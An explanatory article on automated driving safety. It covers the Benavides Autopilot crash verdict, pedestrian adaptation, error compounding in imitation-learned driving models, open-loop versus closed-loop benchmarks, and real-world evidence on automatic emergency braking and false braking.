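The car had detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Tesla's stop-sign feature did not reach early-access owners until the following year, so this car could recognise the sign but was not designed to stop for it. McGee testified that he knew this, but he also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Its collision warning and emergency braking were both designed to work at speeds up to 90 mph.

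About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed McGee a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with another visual alert and no stated reason.

That alert came too late. At 62 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 97 metres to stop, so McGee would have needed a warning about 3.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking with a delay of 0.3 seconds could have been triggered as late as 2.3 seconds before impact. If the car had braked automatically when Autopilot switched off, it would still have hit the Tahoe, at about 35 mph. McGee acknowledged that if he had been watching the road, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph.

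#### What each side argued

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had sold a system that encouraged inattention and did little to prevent it. They said Autopilot lacked a limit on where drivers could use it, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road.

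Tesla's records also showed that McGee had often ignored the car's warnings to pay attention. In three months of ownership, he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got around these by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. During the final drive, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have brought another strikeout.

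In a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone because he was speeding in the dark, had overridden the cruise control and was searching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that none would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that holding carmakers liable for those few would discourage them from offering such features.

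The evidence about causation was mixed. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have triggered. Another, Mary Cummings, thought complacency and confusion about Autopilot had caused the crash, but she had no study showing that the name confused users. She accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. But she thought Tesla's later recall remedy would probably have prevented the crash by suspending McGee's access to Autopilot that day.

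The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. Pressing the accelerator normally suggests that the driver has seen the road and wants to continue, and a car that often braked while the driver was accelerating would be dangerous. But McGee had his foot on the pedal while he was looking at the floor. A camera that showed where he was looking could have helped the car distinguish a distracted driver from one who meant to continue.

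Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2016 that without Autopilot, the car would brake only at the last second, because it could not predict whether the driver would steer around the obstacle. With automatic steering on, he said, the computer could predict the car's probable path and brake earlier. That reasoning suggests that Autopilot should have made the collision on Card Sound Road easier to predict, although McGee's use of the accelerator made his intentions less clear.

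#### Would earlier action have caused false alarms?

The US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups support Tesla on appeal. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that braking for hazards outside the lane would have increased false braking and could have caused collisions with cars behind. This is a serious objection on ordinary roads, because whenever the road bends, the car briefly points at trees, signs or parked vehicles that it will never reach.

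The objection is weaker where a road ends at a T-junction. A driver stopping gently, at 3 m/s², has to start braking 128 metres away at 62 mph. When McGee's car was 97 metres from the Tahoe, a warning could still have worked, and an attentive driver would normally have been braking already. A driver planning to turn would also have needed to slow down a lot. The car had detected the end of the drivable road, so its software had some of the information it needed to tell the junction from a bend.

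The Chamber's argument also applies mainly to braking. A false chime would not have endangered a car behind, so the carmaker could have set it to sound at a much lower probability of collision. But a chime might not have saved Benavides, because McGee had already heard five on that drive. A distinct, urgent alarm might have been more effective than another reminder to pay attention, but we can't tell from the record.

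#### The verdict and appeal

In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla owes more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*.

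Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (*Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, Daily Record, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict on 9 November (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

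If the verdict stands, it will complicate the usual view that the driver is responsible at Level 2. McGee accepted that responsibility, and the jury assigned him most of the blame, but it also held Tesla liable for how its design and warnings influenced him when he was supposed to be supervising.

### Pedestrians who expect cars to stop

Pedestrians also adapt to automatic braking. Urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball models a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each would like to go first but would rather wait than collide. Pedestrians can't be sure that a human driver is paying attention or willing to stop, so many wait at the kerb. An automated car that reliably yields removes much of this doubt. Millard-Ball therefore expects pedestrians to step out more freely, which would slow automated cars in busy parts of cities.

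The pedestrian's choice follows the same rule as the car's decision to brake, which weighs how bad each outcome is by how likely it is. Someone who considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as waiting for a car to pass should step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 100,000. They wait if they think a human driver fails to stop once in 10,000 times, but go if they think an automated car fails once in a million.

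If pedestrians step out more often in front of automated cars, this can cancel out the benefit of more reliable braking. Suppose pedestrians step out in front of human drivers in one encounter in 1,000, and the drivers fail to stop in one of every 10,000 such cases. That gives one collision in 10 million encounters. If pedestrians step out in front of automated cars in half of all encounters, and the cars fail to stop one time in a million, there is one collision in 2 million encounters. The automated cars hit people five times as often even though they are 100 times as reliable at stopping. These numbers are illustrative, and the real effect depends on how much pedestrians change their behaviour.

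A reliable prediction also can't shorten the stopping distance. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph, the car hits them at about 22 mph even if it detects them immediately and brakes firmly. Pedestrians who have learned to trust robotaxis may also misjudge the next car, since they often can't tell from the kerb whether software or a person is driving, or whether the car has automatic braking.

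## How acting changes what the model sees

A car's actions change its next image within a tenth of a second, while people take weeks or months to adapt to automatic braking. The car's actions also change what engineers can learn from its records. If a car brakes for a pedestrian, the record contains no direct evidence of whether it would have hit them without braking, and the maker may use that record to train the next version of the software.

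### Small errors that grow

Engineers train many driving models to imitate what human drivers did at each image in a recording. Suppose such a model steers slightly too far right, and the car moves 30 centimetres towards the kerb. Good drivers rarely get that close to the kerb, so the training data contain few images from that position, and the model's next action is more likely to be wrong. If it steers right again, the next image will be even less like the training data.

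Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much harm this can do. Let ε be the model's error rate in the situations the human driver encountered, and *T* the number of decisions in a drive. If errors did not affect later images, the model would make *T*ε errors on average. Because they do, the model can do more harm than the human by an amount that grows as *T*²ε, with the harm from each decision scored from 0 to 1.

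If a model makes 10 decisions a second for 10 seconds, *T* is 100. With an error rate ε of 0.1%, independent errors would average 0.1 per drive. In the worst case, the first error puts the car in a situation so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong too. The chance of a first error is about 10%, and it comes on average halfway through, with 50 decisions left, so the model averages about 5 errors per drive. The upper limit, *T*²ε, is 10. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds doubles the average for independent errors to 0.2, but nearly quadruples the worst-case average to about 19.

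The formula is useful only while *T*ε is below 1, so it is uninformative for long drives. Over 10 minutes, the same model makes 6,000 decisions, but *T*²ε gives an upper limit of 36,000 errors.

Most errors are also less harmful than the worst case, because a car that drifts on a straight road can usually steer back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an expert who took over after any single error could limit the extra harm from it to *u*, the total extra harm is at most *uT*ε. With *u* = 5, the total for the 10-second drive is at most 0.5. But here ε is the error rate in the situations that the model's own actions lead to, a rate that we can't measure from recordings of good human driving.

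Later theoretical results differ on how common severe growth is. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain imitation with a suitable training loss can keep total error proportional to *T*. Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Human drivers do not meet the first assumption, and Foster and colleagues found that growth with *T*² can be unavoidable when the expert's actions vary.

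Steering may be harder still, because an angle can be slightly wrong at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look harmless. If an offset of 1 centimetre grew by 10% at each decision, it would reach 1.2 metres after 50 decisions, or five seconds at ten decisions per second. The paper also finds that plain imitation avoids this growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path.

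### Training on the model's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects training data from the situations a model's own actions lead to. Engineers first train a model on an expert's driving. They then let the model drive, record the situations that arise, and ask the expert what they would have done in each one. They add these situations and answers to the original data, train a new model on everything, and repeat. If the model drifts towards the kerb, the next version is trained on examples of how to steer back.

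Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a floating track. A model trained only on human laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, they added about 1,000 images in each round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

Letting a poor model drive on public roads just to record its mistakes would be dangerous, so researchers use simulators. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane and follows other vehicles but cannot turn at junctions. A program with access to the map, rather than a person, calculated a path back to the correct line from wherever the car had drifted. Across 433 simulated scenes, openpilot scored 0.38 out of 1 as shipped and 0.77 after training on human drives.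 Corrective training then raised this to 0.91.

The improvement was in steering. The car was still at fault for hitting something in front of it in about 15 scenes. The corrections never included slowing down, and braking still depended on openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead and a hand-written speed rule. Without that rule, the number of such scenes rose to 76. The experiment therefore does not show whether DAgger can teach a model emergency braking.

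### Where turns fail

In a second study, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, looked for the point where small errors become failures. They tested end-to-end models on 269 turns in three simulators built from recordings of real roads. On recorded images, four of the models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. When the same models drove in the simulators, they completed 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator.

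To test the effect of a small error, the researchers rotated the car by 4° as it entered junctions where a model normally succeeded. When they rotated it in the direction that harmed each of three models most, 22 of 88 turns failed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each planned path to correct the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with three when the rotations were the same size but in random directions.

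These experiments are good evidence that small heading errors cause many of the failures, but unfamiliar images probably cause some too. Models whose developers had trained them or reported results in a particular simulator completed 64% of turns in that "home" simulator and 36% in others. The results also depend on conditions that the study held fixed. With a different steering controller, one model completed half as many turns.

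The adapted openpilot model completed 19% of turns in one simulator as shipped, 51% after training on human drives and 76% after DAgger. Its completion rate also rose in the two simulators where it had not trained with DAgger, from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%.

The researchers then tried a more direct remedy, pushing the simulated car off its line at junctions and training the model to return. The new model recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, while a model trained equally long without them recovered from 14, but the number of ordinary turns it completed did not rise in any simulator. It had learned to correct its position largely by following the navigation route, which in one simulator ran metres away from the lane at corners. Of 12 turns there that the earlier model drove cleanly, the new model completed only two. When the researchers supplied a route that matched the lane, it completed 11.

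### Learning the wrong cue

A model can learn to rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right action in its training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the training images include the dashboard, a model can learn to predict braking from the light instead of from the road. When that model drives the car, it does not brake, because the light it relies on comes on only after it brakes.

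The shortcut would score very well in a test on recorded data. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 decisions, and the driver brakes once, for 20 decisions in a row. A model that copies the brake light is wrong only when braking starts and when it ends. It is therefore right 99.8% of the time, but it would never start braking if it controlled the car.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden confounder, a factor that affects both the braking and the light. In the recordings, the hazard makes the driver brake and braking turns on the light, so the braking and the light each predict the other. When the model takes over, the hazard affects the light through the model's own actions instead of the driver's.

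De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard light only as an illustration and ran their experiments on simpler control tasks and Atari games. They gave one model the normal input and another the same input plus the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. In *Pong*, the model with the extra information predicted the expert's recorded actions better but played worse.

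They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than a model that did not. When driving, however, the first model covered only 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the second, and had about twice as many collisions. This fits the same explanation, because past positions show whether the car was already slowing or turning, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

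Covering the dashboard light would not remove every such cue, because falling speed also reveals that the driver is braking. To find out which cues matter, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any combination of its inputs. They then compared combinations either by having the network perform the task with them or by asking the expert what to do in situations where they led to different actions. In the car, an expert would brake for a pedestrian whether or not the light was on, so the light is not a reason to brake. DAgger can also help, because its new data include moments when the light is off but the expert would brake.

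### Crashes that braking prevents

If an emergency braking system stops a car in front of a pedestrian, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The car might have hit the pedestrian, the pedestrian might have stepped back, or the driver might have braked half a second later. The records of an unnecessary stop can therefore be identical to those of a stop that saved a life, whereas a missed hazard can end in a visible crash.

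False braking is easy to label when a car brakes for a shadow or a steel plate, because the video shows that there was nothing to hit. Labelling is much harder when a person was close to the car's path, because the correct label depends on what that person and the driver would have done if the car had not braked. Engineers can simulate the encounter without the braking, but the result depends on the behaviour they assume for both.

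Treating every stop without a crash as a false positive would make the next model dangerous. Suppose 1,000 similar encounters each carry a 10% risk of a collision if the car does not brake. The car brakes in 950 of them and prevents every collision. It misses the hazard in the other 50, a random subset, and five of those end in a crash. The records contain five crashes in 1,000 encounters, or 0.5%. If the next model learned that figure as the risk of not braking, and the car braked only when the predicted risk was at least 1%, it would not brake in these encounters. About 100 of the next 1,000 would then end in a crash.

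Engineers can avoid this mistake by recording the car's action and the outcome, then estimating the risk only from encounters in which the car did not brake. In this example, that gives five crashes in 50 encounters, the correct 10%. In practice, a car brakes least often when the danger seems low, so the encounters without braking are not a fair sample. Switching the brakes off at random would produce a fair sample, but it would expose people to crashes the system could have prevented.

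A safer option is to run a new version of the software without connecting it to the brakes, and record when it would have braked. If the driver does nothing at those moments and the car passes safely, braking was probably unnecessary. If the driver brakes, it is again unclear whether the car would have crashed otherwise.

### Retraining on altered data

In the example, retraining makes the car stop braking. The next set of records contains 100 crashes in 1,000 encounters, so retraining again makes the car brake again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop, in which acting on a model's predictions changes the data that the next model learns from. The paper calls a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged.

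They proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

*s* < γ/β

The sensitivity *s* measures how far the data shift when the model's internal numbers change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards from its lowest point, and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes with the data and the model. Retraining converges if *s* is small enough.

For a model that predicts one number and trains on squared error, the ratio γ/β is 1. In an example with exaggerated figures, cars slow down more where a model predicts a higher crash risk, so the observed risk is 10% minus *s* times the predicted risk. If *s* is 0.5 and the first prediction is 5%, the next three predictions are 7.5%, 6.25% and 6.9%, and they eventually settle at about 6.7%. If *s* is 1.5, the predictions go from 5% to 2.5%, 6.25%, 0.6% and 9.1%, moving further from the stable value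 of 4% each time.

A fixed braking threshold can make the data extremely sensitive to the model's scores, because lowering a score from 1.1% to 0.9% switches the braking off. This is why the braking example swings back and forth. A more gradual response, such as slowing down a little at low scores, reduces the sensitivity. The proof also requires a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum, which neural networks generally do not have, so a carmaker cannot use the condition as a guarantee.

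A stable model can still be unsafe. It predicts accurately in the traffic that results from its own actions, but another model might lead to fewer crashes.

### Recorded tests and driving tests

An open-loop test cannot detect any of these feedback effects. Closed-loop tests can reveal some of them, but the tests differ in how other road users behave. *DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes three arrangements.

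| Test | The car's images | Other road users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Recorded | Repeat the recording | Errors have no consequences |
| Closed-loop with replayed traffic | Simulated from the car's new position | Repeat the recording | Nobody reacts to the car |
| Closed-loop with reactive traffic | Simulated from the car's new position | Follow software rules or models | Their reactions may be unrealistic |

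Replayed traffic can make sensible driving look dangerous. In the openpilot experiments, a car could stop when the human had stopped, set off slightly later than the human did, and be hit from behind because the vehicle behind it still moved as it had in the recording.

Researchers have known for years that open-loop scores can mislead. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) credits Codevilla and colleagues with an early warning that such scores may not explain how well a model drives. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that path error, the distance between a model's planned path and the human driver's, did not predict how well the model drove in closed loop. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best path errors on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with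 no information about the road. That network is a real counterpart to the brake-light shortcut.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for newer models. Its closed-loop measure is the driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes in which other traffic reacts to the car. The score combines how much of each route the car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

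The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score across seven methods. A rank correlation compares two orderings, and this one would be −1 if lower path error always meant better driving. The standard formula gives an even weaker correlation of −0.14 for the seven published pairs. The model UniAD, for example, had the lowest path error but the second-lowest driving score.

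Another open-loop score tracked driving score much more closely. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, checks whether a four-second plan would avoid collisions, stay on the road, keep enough distance from other vehicles, make progress and be comfortable. Across eight methods, its combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone but only 0.45 for collision avoidance, partly because nearly all the methods scored above 98% on collision avoidance.

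Some rankings still changed between the two benchmarks. The SafeDrive model ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, although it had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, which has little effect on the score for a four-second plan but can lead to delays and penalties over a whole route. This explanation is doubtful for SafeDrive, because two models that moved ahead of it on Bench2Drive had made less progress on NAVSIM, and the version of Bench2Drive used in this comparison leaves penalties for slow driving out of the driving score. Slow driving may well reverse rankings in other cases.

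Eight methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a common approximation, a correlation of 0.90 in a sample of this size is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98, and the reported −0.36 is compatible with one from about −0.9 to 0.6. The methods also differ in sensors, networks and training data, and the same model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

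The high correlation also depends on including weak models. Among the four models with the best NAVSIM scores, the correlation falls to 0.6. Similarly, in the turning study, models with nearly equal NAVSIM scores completed very different shares of turns. Safety-aware open-loop scores may therefore be more useful for rejecting poor models than for choosing between good ones.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives two causes of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. The images a model receives while driving differ from the recorded images it was trained on, and minimising its training error is not the same as driving well. Gao and colleagues saw the second problem in the openpilot work, where a version trained longer on human drives had the lowest path error in its group but caused the largest increase in at-fault failures.

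Open-loop results are more useful for comparing models that share a design. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Waymo researchers found that giving one family of models more data and computing power reduced both open-loop errors and closed-loop failures along predictable curves. The relationship did not hold between different designs. A developer who enlarges an existing model can therefore learn something from recorded drives, but one who switches to a new design needs to let the new model drive, at least in simulation, before trusting the comparison.

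## Automatic emergency braking on the road

AEB has been in ordinary cars long enough for researchers to measure its effect in crash records as well as simulators. The largest US studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA share data. Nine carmakers listed the safety features they had built into 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched these lists to police crash reports from 16 states.

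*A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) found that vehicles with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than vehicles without it. The comparison covers more than half a million such crashes, so the 95% confidence interval is only 48% to 50%. Every vehicle with AEB also had forward collision warning, so the 49% is the effect of warning and braking together. This result is close to the 50% reduction in Cicchino's 2017 study, which used older cars and a different method.

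The benefit has grown slowly. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports a reduction of 45.5% for vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023.

### How PARTS made the comparison

The narrow interval accounts only for chance, so the result still depends on whether the two groups of vehicles were comparable. PARTS could not calculate crashes per mile because it did not know how far each vehicle had traveled. Like Cicchino's pickup study, it estimated the vehicles' exposure to traffic from how often other vehicles hit them from behind.

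| | Ran into the vehicle ahead | Struck from behind | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58% lower for vehicles with AEB. The reduction was 49% after PARTS adjusted for differences such as driver age, weather, speed limit and model year.

Model year was the hardest factor to adjust for. New vehicles have fewer crashes for reasons unrelated to AEB, and from model year 2020 on, too few vehicles lacked AEB for a direct comparison. PARTS measured the trend among vehicles without AEB from 2015 to 2019 and assumed that it continued to 2023. If it did not, the estimates for the newest vehicles are wrong, and part of the improvement since 2015 may not be real. This problem will grow as vehicles without AEB disappear.

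The measure of exposure could also exaggerate the benefit if AEB makes a vehicle more likely to be struck from behind. If AEB raises that risk by 20%, as in Cicchino's 2017 study, the real reduction would be about 39%. Some of the extra crashes would come from false braking, so part of the harm AEB causes would increase its estimated benefit.

PARTS cites a separate comparison, based on the mileage of individual vehicles, that supports its choice of exposure measure. The pickup study also suggests that the bias is small. F&I and Showroom's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes Studies Say* gives the study's reduction as 43% per registered truck and 34% by the other measure. The bias would have made the second figure higher than the first. But owners of trucks with AEB may drive less, which would inflate the 43%.

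Another weakness is that PARTS knew which vehicles left the factory with AEB but not whether drivers had switched it off, which makes AEB look less effective than it is. If a tenth of drivers had switched it off, a system that prevents 54% of these crashes when it is on would appear to prevent 49%.

### Serious crashes and pedestrians

The second study separates crashes by the worst injury that police recorded. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

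| Crashes included | Fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Fewer crashes into pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| All, with or without injury | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | Not estimated |
| Any injury, including possible ones | Not estimated | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

For crashes into the vehicle ahead, the reduction was smallest for serious and fatal injuries. If AEB worked equally well in every crash, the reduction would be largest for these injuries, because crashes that AEB makes less severe move into milder categories. AEB therefore seems to do much less in the most violent crashes, and PARTS suggests that many of these involve high speeds or impaired drivers. The data included too few deaths to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone.

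The pedestrian results compare vehicles whose AEB was designed to detect people with all vehicles that lacked this feature. Pedestrians include cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. PARTS left out crashes without a recorded injury because many are never reported to the police. If a car brakes and hits someone at 10 mph instead of 30, the crash therefore still counts if the person has a bruise. This makes the estimated reduction in crashes with any injury a poor measure of how much AEB reduces the severity of impacts, but the estimated reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries is only slightly higher.

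This benefit is less certain than the one for crashes between vehicles. In the first study, the unadjusted counts imply a 26% reduction in crashes with pedestrians, but statistical adjustments lowered it to 9%, so a small error in the adjustments could matter. If vehicles with pedestrian detection were struck from behind 10% more often than the others for the same amount of driving, the 9% reduction would disappear. The real difference in how often they were struck may well be smaller than 10%, because some of the vehicles without pedestrian detection had ordinary AEB.

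### Darkness and other difficult conditions

AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes into the vehicle ahead in the dark than in daylight, and it was also less effective on wet roads, in bad weather and on bends. PARTS found no difference between day and night for pedestrian crashes, but this is weak evidence that the systems work equally well in both. Only about 4,200 of the pedestrian crashes involved vehicles with the feature, and dividing them by light and street lighting leaves small groups. PARTS also did not detect any benefit from automatic high beams on unlit roads.

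AEB was less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck, although these groups were small. Detection may be part of the problem, because a motorcycle is narrow and the high, open rear of some trucks looks little like the back of a car. PARTS calls for more research on how well the systems detect unusual vehicles.

AEB was also about 4% more effective for every 1,000-pound (about 450-kilogram) decrease in the striking vehicle's maximum loaded weight. Heavy-duty pickups showed no statistically significant reduction in crashes. Heavier vehicles may need more distance to stop, but they also differ from cars in shape, use and equipment, and PARTS could not separate these possible causes.

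More surprisingly, AEB was less effective on roads with low speed limits, where stopping is easier. Such roads tend to have more junctions, where AEB was also less effective. A car turning across the driver's path appears with less warning than one already ahead.

### Investigations of false braking

Crash studies miss most false braking, because it usually ends without a crash. The public evidence comes mainly from complaints and recalls.

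NHTSA opened an investigation of unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022. It covered nearly 695,000 cars, and the agency had received about 300 complaints. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph on a highway with nothing in front of them. The braking came from cruise control and driver-assistance features, not from AEB. Tesla updated the software early that year. Mint, citing Reuters, reports that incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before NHTSA closed the investigation. The agency concluded that the braking posed little risk because the cars generally stayed in their lanes and were not in significant danger of being hit from behind.

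That conclusion is plausible for moderate braking. In the earlier example of two cars travelling 15 metres apart at 60 mph, the second car hit the first when a false alarm kept the first braking at 7 m/s². If the first car instead slows by 15 mph at 3 m/s², and the second driver does the same 1.5 seconds later, the gap never falls below about five metres.

NHTSA began investigating automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the Honda Insight and Passport in 2024. In January 2025 it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, which covered 295,125 vehicles from model years 2019 to 2023. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* puts the total at 475 reports of false braking. Three reports involved a crash, and two alleged injuries. Honda had issued no recall at that point.

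Honda said that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. It added that dealers' technicians could not reproduce the fault and had told owners that their cars were working normally. Failing to reproduce a rare fault is weak evidence that a car is working normally. If a car brakes falsely once every 10,000 miles, the chance that it will do so on a 20-mile test drive is about 1 in 500.

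False braking can be more dangerous in a heavy truck, which may stop in the middle of a motorway lane. NHTSA began investigating Freightliner trucks for false braking in 2023, and the investigation was still open in November 2026. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, in the trucking magazine Land Line, says the agency had reviewed hundreds of reports, including 24 of crashes, 13 of alleged injuries and one of a death. Another Land Line article mentions only 18 complaints, some about trucks that braked to a complete stop with no obstacle ahead. The larger total probably includes reports from the manufacturer as well as from drivers.

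Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, recalled more than 6,000 trucks that same month for a fault that did not involve a learned model. The radar software failed to save its settings and went back to a default with the wrong mounting position for the radar. It could then treat a stationary or slow vehicle in the left lane as if it were in the truck's path. Retraining a detector would not have helped, because the radar had detected a real object and the software had put it in the wrong place. Land Line reports that Paccar expects 0.1% of the trucks to have the fault, which would be about six, although the company had already received eight reports. Rounding, or several reports about one truck, could explain the difference.

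Driverless cars also brake for no apparent reason, according to a study by Missy Cummings of George Mason University, an expert witness for the plaintiffs in the *Benavides* case. She told Land Line that she is especially worried about the same pattern in trucks. Her finding concerns software that drives the whole time, so it is weak evidence of how often AEB brakes falsely in a car with a human driver. A driverless car also has nobody at the wheel to press the accelerator when it brakes unnecessarily.

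### Why complaint counts are not rates

The number of complaints depends on how many people choose to complain as well as on how often cars brake falsely. NHTSA itself had received 106 complaints about the Hondas, or 36 per 100,000 cars, compared with about 43 per 100,000 for Tesla when the Tesla investigation opened. Counting all 475 Honda reports, which came from more sources, raises Honda's rate to 161 per 100,000, nearly four times Tesla's. The two companies' cars had also been on the road for different lengths of time, which further limits the comparison.

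Report counts also don't account for how far people drove or how many false brakings went unreported. If each Honda had covered 12,000 miles a year for three years, the fleet would have driven 10.6 billion miles, or about 22 million miles for each of the 475 reports. If one false braking in ten led to a report, false braking would happen once every 2.2 million miles, and most owners would never experience it. If only one in 1,000 did, it would happen once every 22,000 miles, or about once every two years for each driver.

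Publicity can also change the number of complaints. Complaints about Tesla's braking increased after the company stopped using radar in 2021, but they also increased after a recall over false braking that year. Some owners may have learned from the news that the problem was known and that they could report it.

Tesla's later decline is equally hard to interpret. NHTSA credits the software updates of early 2022, but incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, long after those updates. Later updates may have helped. Owners may also have stopped using the feature, got used to overriding it, or decided that complaining was pointless. The decline is good evidence that fewer people were reporting the problem, but only moderate evidence that fewer cars had it.

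To calculate a rate, investigators would need the number of false activations and the distance driven with the system on. A connected car can record activations and distance, but someone still has to decide which activations were false. PARTS hopes to add data from connected cars to its studies, and these data would also show whether AEB was on before a crash. Until then, nobody outside the carmakers can compare the benefit of AEB with the harm from false braking on the same scale, as the rule for when to brake requires.

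### The US standard

The US government now wants AEB to do more than current systems do. Congress ordered a minimum standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. According to National Law Review's summary, a car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. The pedestrian tests take place in both daylight and darkness.

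The limit of 62 mph covers two kinds of test. In tests at up to 80 km/h (50 mph), the car must avoid the collision even if the driver does nothing. In the faster tests, the driver brakes, but not hard enough, and the car must add the remaining braking force.

A car with a braking delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s² would have to trigger the brakes 63 metres away, 2.3 seconds before the predicted impact, to stop from 62 mph without the driver's help. To stop for a pedestrian from 45 mph, it would have to trigger them 1.7 seconds before. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 2.4 metres in that time, so the car would have to brake while someone crossing from the side was still beside its path. Many pedestrians can still stop at that point, so a system that brakes early enough to protect people who keep walking will sometimes brake for people who would have stopped.

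To limit false braking, NHTSA included two tests, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. These tests can detect a crude system that brakes for any metal object, but engineers can prepare for the fixed scenes. The tests don't include overpass shadows or guardrails on bends, which truck drivers described when they wrote to NHTSA about false braking. A car could pass both tests and still brake falsely often enough to annoy its owner.

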